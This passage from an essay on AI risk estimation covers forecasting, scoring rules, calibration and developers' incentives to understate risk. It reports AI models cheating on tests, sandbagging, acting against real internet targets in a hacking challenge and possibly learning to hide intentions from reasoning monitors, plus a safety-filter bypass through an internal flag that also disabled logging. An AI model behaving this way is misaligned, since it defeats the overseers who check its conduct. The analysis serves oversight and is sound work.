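Other comparisons had similar results. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it extrapolated their performance.

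Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the systems receive the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that as of 11 August no forecaster on the benchmark had reliably beaten that price. A system can therefore do well by staying close to it. A regulator asking about sabotage by an unreleased model has no market price to give the system.

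AI forecasters can answer thousands of related questions cheaply, which would reveal inconsistencies that nobody would ask a human panel to look for. Their owners can restrict them to old data and test them on events that have since happened. Governments have begun to use them, and the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

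Oversight bodies need answers to conditional questions, such as how likely harm is if a regulator requires monitoring and how likely it is otherwise. These are among the questions on which AI forecasters' ability is least proven. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, drawing on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's experts thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

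Even a good conditional forecast may not show what effect a rule would have. If regulators required monitoring mainly for the most dangerous models, harm would be more common among monitored models even if monitoring reduced it. To test whether AI systems can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

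Top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Events given a 5% chance do sometimes happen, and these errors may all reflect a single mistake about the pace of progress. But an assessor who relies on such forecasters should also estimate the risk if models improve faster than forecast.

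Many of these systems are built on commercial language models, so a regulator might use a developer's own model to judge that developer. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of forecaster, a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and would not act in the world. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, including why people write what they do. The other would use those theories to answer questions such as how likely an action is to cause harm.

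The answer would be an average over all the theories, weighted by how well the evidence supports them. If two theories are equally well supported, and one implies that an action is safe while the other implies a 4% chance of harm, the system should estimate a 2% chance. A system that settled on the first theory would estimate zero. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action if the probability of harm exceeds a set limit.

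The proposal would give an oversight body a probability of harm for each action, which is far more useful than one rating for a whole model. The limit on acceptable risk would have to be very strict, though, because small risks add up over millions of actions a day. Checking that events forecast at one in a million really are that rare would also take millions of cases with known outcomes. The oversight body would have to trust the forecaster instead of the agent, which may be easier if the forecaster truly has no goals.

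### The case against using these numbers

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that a state must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a probability can justify a restriction only if it has reliable support. They find no past cases, tested theory or forecaster's track record to support estimates of extinction risk.

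Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no reference class for extinction from AI, and that substitutes such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine. Their argument is convincing for extinction, but they also say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. For the behaviours that regulators mostly have to judge, the available records are much closer to an insurer's than to none at all. Evaluators have tested dozens of models for cheating and sabotage, and the 2026 incidents show how some behaved towards real targets, though these records go out of date as models change.

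A theory can replace direct experience. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they can estimate the chance of one from thousands of small impacts, using the relationship between an asteroid's size and how often one hits. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI. Jones and colleagues' method of extrapolating from a small set of test queries to a larger one is arguably a modest equivalent, since it also predicts rare extremes from common cases and has passed some tests. But it predicts only what a model will write. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a validated theory for the later steps, in which institutions respond and harm spreads or doesn't.

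Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could detect from a track record that a forecaster habitually overstates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never answers below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

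That number is so large because they assume the two forecasters answer different questions, only 1% of which are about rare events. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,400 questions would be enough under the same scoring rule. The forecasters could collect that many about rare software failures or rare misbehaviour by models. Nobody can collect that many about extinction, so the main difficulty is again knowing whether skill at one kind of question carries over to another.

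Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who believe AI is enormously powerful are more likely to work on it and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting. This is a good reason to be careful with panels of volunteers. They add that some scoring rules penalise a forecast of nearly zero so heavily that an uncertain forecaster should answer near the top of their range. This argument is less persuasive, because a forecaster who is 90% sure that a risk is one in a million and 10% sure that it is 1% should say 0.1%, which is the correct probability for a single event.

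Uncertainty also weakens their policy advice. They say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but a reader replied that nobody can be confident of this if the risk is impossible to estimate. Their safer recommendation is to choose policies that would do some good whether the risk is high or negligible. Requiring developers to report incidents is arguably such a policy. But a regulator deciding whether to block a particular model can't always find such an option.

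Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. In the preface to the October repost, they write that quantifying forecasts is usually good, and mention that Narayanan advises LEAP. They favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects if the question is meaningful. Metaculus forecasters, for example, gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by results in graduate exams, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider nearly useless for policy. Their argument therefore doesn't undermine most of an oversight body's estimates. It applies most strongly to the final step from a model's misbehaviour to the end of humanity.

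### Saying how much nobody knows

A single probability doesn't distinguish a risk that people understand from one they have barely studied. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting two other numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Both come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics from the 1960s and 1970s.

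If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that you haven't seen, the Belief that you will roll a star is 1/6, because only one side is sure to have one. The Plausibility is 4/6, because four sides might. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides they had seen. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures ignorance, and it disappears once you have seen every side.

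Lohn gives an example in which two experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and 20%. An analyst considers each expert 30% reliable, so 30% of each opinion counts as evidence and the other 70% as ignorance. For the first expert, the evidence for a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 and the evidence against is 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255.

| | For catastrophe | Against | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
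| First expert | 0.045 | 0.255 | 0.7 |
| Second expert | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| Combined | 0.078 | 0.419 | 0.503 |

To combine the experts, the analyst multiplies every entry in the first row by every entry in the second. A product counts as evidence for catastrophe if both entries support it, or if one does and the other is ignorance:

(0.045 × 0.06) + (0.045 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.06) = 0.0762

Two products pair evidence for catastrophe with evidence against it, and they add up to 0.0261. Dempster's rule discards these products and divides the rest by 1 − 0.0261, which gives a Belief in catastrophe of 0.078, or about 8%. The Plausibility is 1 − 0.419, or 58%. Yager's rule adds the contradictory products to ignorance instead and gives almost the same result here.

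Surprisingly, trusting the experts less nearly doubled the Belief in a catastrophe. If the analyst trusts both completely, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of only 4.2%, because each expert was at least 80% sure that there would be no catastrophe and the rule treats their opinions as independent evidence. For experts who are not independent, such as two who have read the same papers, Lohn suggests a form of averaging called logarithmic pooling, which gives a Belief of 5.2% and a Plausibility of 75% at 30% reliability.

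These numbers can still show what a disagreement is about. In an earlier study, sceptics put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and concerned experts put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against it and the concerned experts thought almost nobody knew anything. The study did not measure this, so it is only a mathematical possibility. If it were true, the two groups should examine the sceptics' evidence against catastrophe, because arguing about the evidence for it would be a waste of time.

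Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions take little effort to ask and would help an oversight body a good deal. An evaluator who says 2% after months of testing would answer them very differently from one who says 2% because the model seems ordinary, and the oversight body could respond to the second by ordering more tests.

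The numbers are harder to use in a decision. An untested model has a Plausibility of 100% for almost any dangerous behaviour, so a rule that blocked every model with a high Plausibility would block all new ones until somebody produced evidence of safety. Some regulators may want such a rule, but it wouldn't help them decide which untested model to examine first. It is also unclear how to check the numbers, because a Belief of 8%, unlike a probability of 8%, does not imply any particular frequency.

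## Checking whether the estimates are calibrated

Checking calibration requires a rule for scoring forecasts against outcomes, and enough outcomes to apply it to. Statisticians worked out good rules decades ago. Outcomes are harder to get, because the events oversight bodies fear most are rare, and because a regulator that acts on a high estimate may prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right.

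### Two scoring rules

Let p be the forecast probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − o)². The logarithmic score, measured in nats, is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both. A 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 and a logarithmic score of 1.61 if the event happens, and 0.04 and 0.22 if it doesn't.

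Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The reported probability p affects only the last term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p. The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected score is again lowest at p = q.

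Other reasonable-looking rules reward dishonesty. If a regulator graded assessors on the absolute difference between p and o, the expected score would be q + p(1 − 2q). This rises with p whenever q is below 50%, so an assessor who thought the chance of sabotage was 20% would do best by reporting zero.

The choice between the two proper scoring rules matters when events are rare. The table shows how much a forecaster loses on average by giving the wrong probability when the true probability is 1%.

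| Forecast | Added to expected Brier score | Added to expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

If the true risk is 1%, a forecaster who reports it honestly expects a Brier score of 0.0099 and a log score of 0.056. Understating the risk tenfold, as 0.1%, worsens the expected Brier score by less than 1% and the expected log score by 25%. The Brier score depends on the difference between the two probabilities, so saying 0.1% instead of 1% adds the same expected penalty as saying 50.9% instead of 50%. A tenfold overstatement adds 100 times as much to the expected Brier score as a tenfold understatement, but only five times as much to the expected log score. An oversight body that relied on the Brier score would hardly notice an assessor who habitually understated rare dangers.

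The log score's own drawback, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out, is that a forecaster who gives zero probability to something possible has an infinitely bad expected score, whereas the expected Brier score is only finitely bad. One careless zero could cancel out thousands of good forecasts. An organiser can prevent this by forbidding forecasts below, say, one in a million, which limits the penalty to 13.8 nats.

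Neither scoring rule helps much if none of the forecast events occur. On every question where the event doesn't occur, a forecaster who said 0.1% scores better than one who correctly said 1%. The forecaster who said 1% can get the better total score only if an event occurs.

### Reading a reliability diagram

Scores rank forecasters but don't reveal what kind of mistakes they make. A reliability diagram does. To draw one, an evaluator groups forecasts of similar size and plots a point for each group, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Points above it mean that the forecaster understated the risk, and points below it mean the opposite. Here is an invented record of 760 forecasts:

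| Forecast | Questions | Events expected | Events observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4 | 9 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 16 | 8% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 24 | 24% |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 29 | 48% |

This forecaster is probably understating small risks by a factor of about two. A calibrated forecaster would see nine or more events in the 1% group only about one time in 50, but would see 24 or more in the 20% group about one time in five. The error is hard to see on an ordinary diagram, where the 20% group looks worst because its point is 4 percentage points above the diagonal, while the 1% group's point is barely above it. Making both axes logarithmic makes the error visible, because equal ratios then take up equal distances.

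The diagram should accompany the scores and not replace them, because a forecaster who gives every model the same average probability can have a single point exactly on the diagonal.

### How little rare events reveal

Suppose an assessor forecasts 100 independent events at 1% each. If the assessor is calibrated, there is a 37% chance that none happens (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the true rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance that none happens. Observing no events therefore raises the odds of a 1% rate over a 2% rate by a factor of only 2.8.

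An auditor can set a limit in advance and reject the forecasts if the number of events reaches it. The next table uses the lowest limit that keeps the chance of rejecting calibrated forecasts at or below 5%.

| Questions forecast at 1% | Reject at | Chance of rejection if the true rate is 2% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 events | 14% | 74% |
| 500 | 10 events | 54% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 16 events | 85% | Almost 100% |

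To detect that an assessor has understated a risk by half, an auditor needs enough questions to expect about ten events if the forecasts are right. That means 1,000 questions for forecasts of 1%, 10,000 for forecasts of 0.1%, and ten million for forecasts of one in a million. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. For forecasts of 1%, 100 questions are often enough to reveal a fivefold error.

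These figures hold only if the events are independent. If an assessor makes 1,000 forecasts that all depend on the assumption that models can't hide their intentions, the forecasts may look excellent for years and then fail together. An auditor should therefore count how many different models, developers and periods the questions cover, as well as the number of questions.

### Scoring events that happen more often

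Oversight bodies can get more outcomes to check estimates against by also asking for forecasts of milder events that might precede the serious ones. For the sabotage question, these could include attempts that monitoring blocks, or planted flaws that code reviewers catch before release. If an assessor expects monitoring to block 40 attempts in a quarter and it blocks 200, the oversight body can tell that something is wrong with the estimate before a million-dollar loss occurs. Developers can do something similar by comparing the rates of misbehaviour they predict before release with the rates they observe afterwards.

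Incident counts are scored the same way, by applying the log score to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual number. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times in late July, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. If two assessors had forecast this count using the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, one who expected a single such run would have given a count of exactly ten a probability of about one in ten million, for a log score of 16.1. One who expected five would have given it 1.8%, for a score of 4.0.

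Incident counts depend on how thoroughly people search. The same commentary reports that one of Anthropic's monitors sampled only 0.2% of some internal traffic. If ten incidents occurred in such traffic and each filled one transcript, the monitor would have a 2% chance of sampling any of them. A forecast of an incident count should specify the search method. Otherwise, a forecaster could appear accurate only because the developer searched badly.

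Public statistics avoid some of this trouble because an outside body compiles them. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey in May and June 2026 included forecasts of the cybercrime losses that the FBI reports each year, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Readers can compare those figures with the FBI's total when it is published, but they will have no way to check the same survey's 0.08% chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress.

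### Forecasting a test before anyone runs it

Test results are especially convenient to forecast because the organiser controls when they become known. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe an example in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with language models available in mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

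| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages come from about 5 people out of 76 and 4 out of 77, so they are uncertain. The 95% interval for the group with language models runs from roughly 1% to 13%. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was therefore probably too high, and the virologists' 40% was far too high, but the overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group is compatible with the data.

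The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst forecasts. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may have mattered more than expertise in the field, but they caution that the differences between groups were noisy. All 77 forecasts also concerned the same trial, so they provide less evidence than forecasts of 77 different trials would. An oversight body would need many such trials to tell which forecasters are calibrated.

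### Carrying calibration over to catastrophes

Someone who predicts test results well may still be badly calibrated about disasters. Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately still disagreed widely, with a median of 0.18% and a middle half running from 0.01% to about 0.7%.

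Few people changed their estimates dramatically after learning the results. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also moved much closer together after people saw the results and one another's forecasts, but this agreement is not evidence of calibration because nobody has data on outbreaks in 2028 yet.

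One way to link a risk that can't be checked to an event that can is to ask forecasters how the risk would change if a particular test result occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a study that did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

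Most participants thought that AI wouldn't reach this level until after 2030. In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. AI had probably also met another of the study's conditions, which was strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats. A regulator that relied on the median dates would have scheduled its safeguards at least five years too late.

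AI passed the test sooner than these experts expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory trial less than forecasters expected. These results are compatible because answering questions about experiments is different from helping a beginner carry them out. So an oversight body can't correct all forecasts about AI and biology by moving them in the same direction.

The conditional estimate also looks doubtful. After o3 had matched the virologists, the people Parry and colleagues surveyed still put the epidemic risk at 0.3%, rather than the roughly 1.5% one might have expected from the conditional estimate, though the event was defined slightly more broadly. They were a different panel and may always have given lower numbers. The earlier experts may also have pictured a much more dangerous system than o3 when asked to imagine AI beating top virologists. An oversight body could check by asking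 the same people again once a condition has been met.

Extrapolating calibration to rare, severe events would be easier to justify if it held up as the tested events became rarer and more severe. Suppose that events forecast at 30% happen as often as forecast, but those forecast at 10%, 3% and 1% happen 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 times as often as forecast. The ratio of actual to forecast frequency grows by a factor of about 1.3 at each step. If that pattern continued, events forecast at 0.01% would happen about six times as often as forecast, and a regulator should read that forecast as about 0.06%. A ratio that stayed close to 1 at every step would be good evidence that the assessor handles small probabilities well.

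An assessor's record on milder events supports their estimate for a catastrophe only if they use the same method for both and both have the same causes. This is plausible for a model's attempts at sabotage, which evaluators can study at several levels of severity, but much less so for the response of governments and hospitals to a disaster larger than any they have handled. An assessor with an excellent record of predicting attempts should therefore get credit for that step in the calculation, but not for the product of all the steps.

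### The classifier gap

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how an estimate can be wrong without a disaster to reveal it. Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The rating relied partly on classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous biological information in real time. The report listed the main exemptions from these filters: a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, a product for US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred other people.

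It left out the contractors on the feedback platforms, where the filters had been off for months. According to The Next Web, most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and their traffic bypassed the filters because it carried a flag meant only for internal use. The flag also turned off logging, so nobody reviewing the filters' records would have seen a problem. Many of the vendors that hired the contractors screened people too loosely to keep out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. The company thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before the company found the gap in April 2026.

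Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the eleven-month gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

No attack occurred, but that doesn't show the original rating was right, because a catastrophe would have been unlikely even if the true risk had been many times higher. Anthropic later corrected the rating to "low". One correction doesn't prove that its estimates are generally too low, but it does show that a factual claim behind this estimate was false. Auditors can check such claims without waiting for a catastrophe.

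An oversight body could ask developers to attach a probability to each factual claim in a risk report, such as "nobody outside the listed groups can use these models without the filters". If a calibrated developer gives 95% to each of 100 claims, about five should be false. The chance that auditors would find 12 or more false claims is less than 1%, provided that the claims are independent. The auditors would have to test each claim on every system through which people reach the models, including any the developer forgot to mention.

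### When a forecast prevents its own test

A regulator that blocks dangerous models can't learn whether they would have caused harm, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. If the regulator blocks every model with an estimated risk above 5%, the reliability diagram will be empty above that level, where the estimates had the most effect. The record will therefore show when assessors underestimate risk, but not when they overestimate it enough to block a model. If an assessor gives 10% to models whose true risk is 1%, the error will stay hidden because those models are never released, whereas some of the models given 1% when their true risk is 10% will go on to cause harm.

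This censoring also gives assessors a reason to misreport. If a regulator adds up Brier scores and ignores blocked models, an assessor who believes the risk is 10% and reports that expects a penalty of 0.09 if the model goes ahead. Raising the estimate until the regulator blocks the model reduces the penalty to zero.

Rewarding forecasters for improving on earlier forecasts creates a different temptation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The company uses a decision market, in which experts take turns revising the forecasts for each option, and pays them for improvements only on the option it chooses. The current forecasts give solar a two in three chance of profit and wind a two in five chance. The last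 expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one in three.

If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind hasn't changed. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. An assessor who knows that everyone overrates a particular safeguard could similarly earn points by getting the regulator to adopt it.

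Chen and colleagues show that strict incentives for honest forecasts require the decision-maker to give every option some chance of being chosen. If a regulator gave a model it would normally block a 5% chance of release, it could multiply the assessor's score by 20 if the model was released. On average, the score would then be the same as if release were certain, so the assessor would gain nothing by influencing the decision. But no responsible regulator would release a model that had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe just to keep its forecasters honest. A regulator could more reasonably randomise between options it considers acceptable, such as two kinds of monitoring, or a small trial this month and one next month.

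Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid random decisions. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts of observable stand-ins for each option's consequences, so that the experts' scores don't depend on the decision. For a blocked model, the stand-in could be the result of a further audit that takes place whether or not the regulator allows the release. The audit may still be a poor guide to what the model would have done in use.

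*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making assessors compete in a zero-sum game. With two assessors, each receives their own score minus the other's. If both have the same information and one is honest, the other can't expect to gain by lying, whichever option the regulator chooses. The incentive to be honest weakens if one assessor knows something that the other doesn't, because they could then gain by steering the regulator towards an option that the other has misjudged.

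A regulator might prefer to ask experts what it should do. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, explains that the Brier score can then encourage bad advice, because it rewards experts for recommending actions with predictable results. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of causing an incident with one safeguard and is certain to cause one with another. An assessor who forecasts honestly expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 for recommending the better safeguard and zero, the best possible score, for recommending the useless one.

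Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that encourages honest recommendations can strictly reward the expert for accurately reporting only one other fact about the recommended action, its expected value to the decision-maker. The rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project, which pay more when the decision turns out well. If the regulator offers shares at a range of prices, the expert buys until the price exceeds what they think a share is worth, which reveals their estimate of the expected value. A public regulator has no shares to sell, but it could pay a bonus that depends on how the decision turns out. The bonus would have to reflect the benefits of a release as well as the harm, or the expert would always recommend blocking it.

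Expected value also doesn't show how likely the worst losses are. A regulator that wants the whole distribution should therefore have one group make recommendations and another make forecasts, and score the forecasters on questions that its decision can't affect.

Even when an oversight body blocks a release, it can sometimes still score the forecast, because another country may allow the release or the developer may use the model internally for months. The body should therefore keep every forecast it acted on, along with the conditions attached to it. The conditions matter because a model used only by the developer's staff has fewer opportunities to cause harm than one released to the public. All these scoring methods also assume that forecasters care only about their scores, which is rarely true of a developer that wants to sell its model.

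## When the developer supplies the evidence and bears the consequences

A developer usually runs most of the tests on its own model, chooses which results to report, and then estimates the risk. It can also lose money if the estimate is high, because an oversight body may delay the release or demand costly safeguards. The developer can still produce a good estimate, but if it makes an error, it is more likely to underestimate the risk than to overestimate it.

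### Four ways to reach a low number

Selective reporting can mislead even when every published figure is true. A model that fails on 3% of runs has only a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. If its developer carries out 20 of these 100-run tests and publishes only the best, there is a 62% chance that the published test shows no failures. Evidence can also go missing without anyone intending it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but spent six days there over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

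A developer can also report every result but interpret the results too leniently. Suppose 1,000 test runs produce two clear failures and ten doubtful ones. The reported failure rate is 0.2% if the team excuses all the doubtful runs and 1.2% if it counts them all. A team can settle on the lower figure without lying. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, companies can easily talk themselves into cutting safety work a little short to keep up with their rivals.

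Training can improve a model's test results more than its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of risky situations, and the developer's tests cover 40% of the kinds of situation it will meet. If the developer trains away the misbehaviour only in those kinds of situation, the rate in tests drops to zero but the true rate drops only to 3%. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. METR raised the related possibility that Anthropic, by training Claude Opus 4 against the cheating it caught, had rewarded the model for cheating where nobody would notice. METR thought the model's limited abilities were strong evidence against this, but found Anthropic's other evidence unconvincing. Tests that the developer has never seen are the best protection, because it can't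 train on them.

Estimates also tend to cluster just below any threshold that triggers a requirement. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true emissions were usually higher (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India*, 2013).

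An oversight body can look for the same pattern in risk reports. If a rule applies at 1%, roughly as many estimates should fall slightly below 1% as slightly above it. If 18 of the 20 estimates closest to 1% were below it, the probability of that happening by chance would be about one in 5,000. The pattern may still be innocent, because developers may add safeguards until the risk really does fall below 1%. The oversight body can distinguish this from understated estimates by checking whether those models have more incidents than forecast.

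### Two estimates for the space shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing seven people. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight near 1 in 100,000, while working engineers had put it near 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

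NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or one in 68. The chance of losing at least two was 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate.

The flight record could not have supported the managers' figure even before the accident. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the programme, and 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of up to 12%. Managers had also treated earlier damage to the rocket seals as a sign of safety, because the shuttles had come back. Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to reassure the government and keep its money coming, or may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

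An outside reviewer can uncover such a gap by questioning the engineers separately, without knowing which explanation is right. METR tried this in 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report. It asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that no one had seen the model deliberately underperform on tests. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. METR had managed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, because if one employee in ten knows of a serious problem, a reviewer has to interview 22 randomly chosen employees for a 90% chance of finding one who does.

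METR achieved more by asking follow-up questions. Anthropic first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, where monitors look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the error to miscommunication inside the company, which resembles Feynman's second explanation.

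### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks have faced this conflict of interest for decades, and there is far more data on them. The international Basel rules require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Capital is expensive, so a bank saves money by reporting a low risk. Regulators began letting large banks estimate risk with their own models, hoping that the capital requirements would match the real risks more closely.

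Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that German banks systematically underreported the risk of their loans, and that banks with more to gain did so more. An earlier version of the paper reported that the default rates banks predicted for regulators were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. The banks nevertheless charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

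An oversight body can look for similar evidence in how a developer uses its own model. If a company says the risk of sabotage is very low but won't give the model access to its own payroll system, someone at the company evidently thinks the risk is higher.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* that banks understated their trading risk more when they were short of capital, and did so especially often when the whole financial system was under stress. Their estimates were therefore least informative when regulators most needed them. An AI developer's estimates may similarly deserve the most suspicion when the developer is running out of money or a rival is about to release a better model.

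Regulators check banks' models of trading risk by counting how often losses exceed the model's estimate. Each day, a bank states a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three times in 250 trading days. Under the Basel Committee's 1996 rules, the bank's capital requirement is roughly the stated loss times a multiplier, which rises with the number of days on which the actual loss was larger.

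| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Probability if the true rate is 1% | Probability if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| 5–9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3% |

The multiplier alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution, and it states a loss that it exceeds on 5% of days. The stated loss is 29% too low. The bank will probably have at least ten exceptions, which raises its multiplier by a third, but it still needs about 6% less capital than an honest bank (0.71 × 4/3 ≈ 0.94). The rule is stronger in practice because supervisors presume that a model with ten exceptions is faulty and require the bank to improve it.

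Oversight bodies could adapt this rule for AI behaviours that are common enough to count. For each behaviour, a developer would state a monthly rate that it is 95% sure the model will not exceed. If the model exceeded the stated rate in four of 20 such forecasts, when one was expected, the oversight body could multiply the developer's later estimates by some factor and demand to see its method. To avoid repeating the Basel problem, the factor has to be large enough to outweigh whatever the developer gained by understating the rates. Catastrophes are too rare to count this way, so the oversight body has to rely on checking the evidence behind those estimates.

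### How large a penalty has to be

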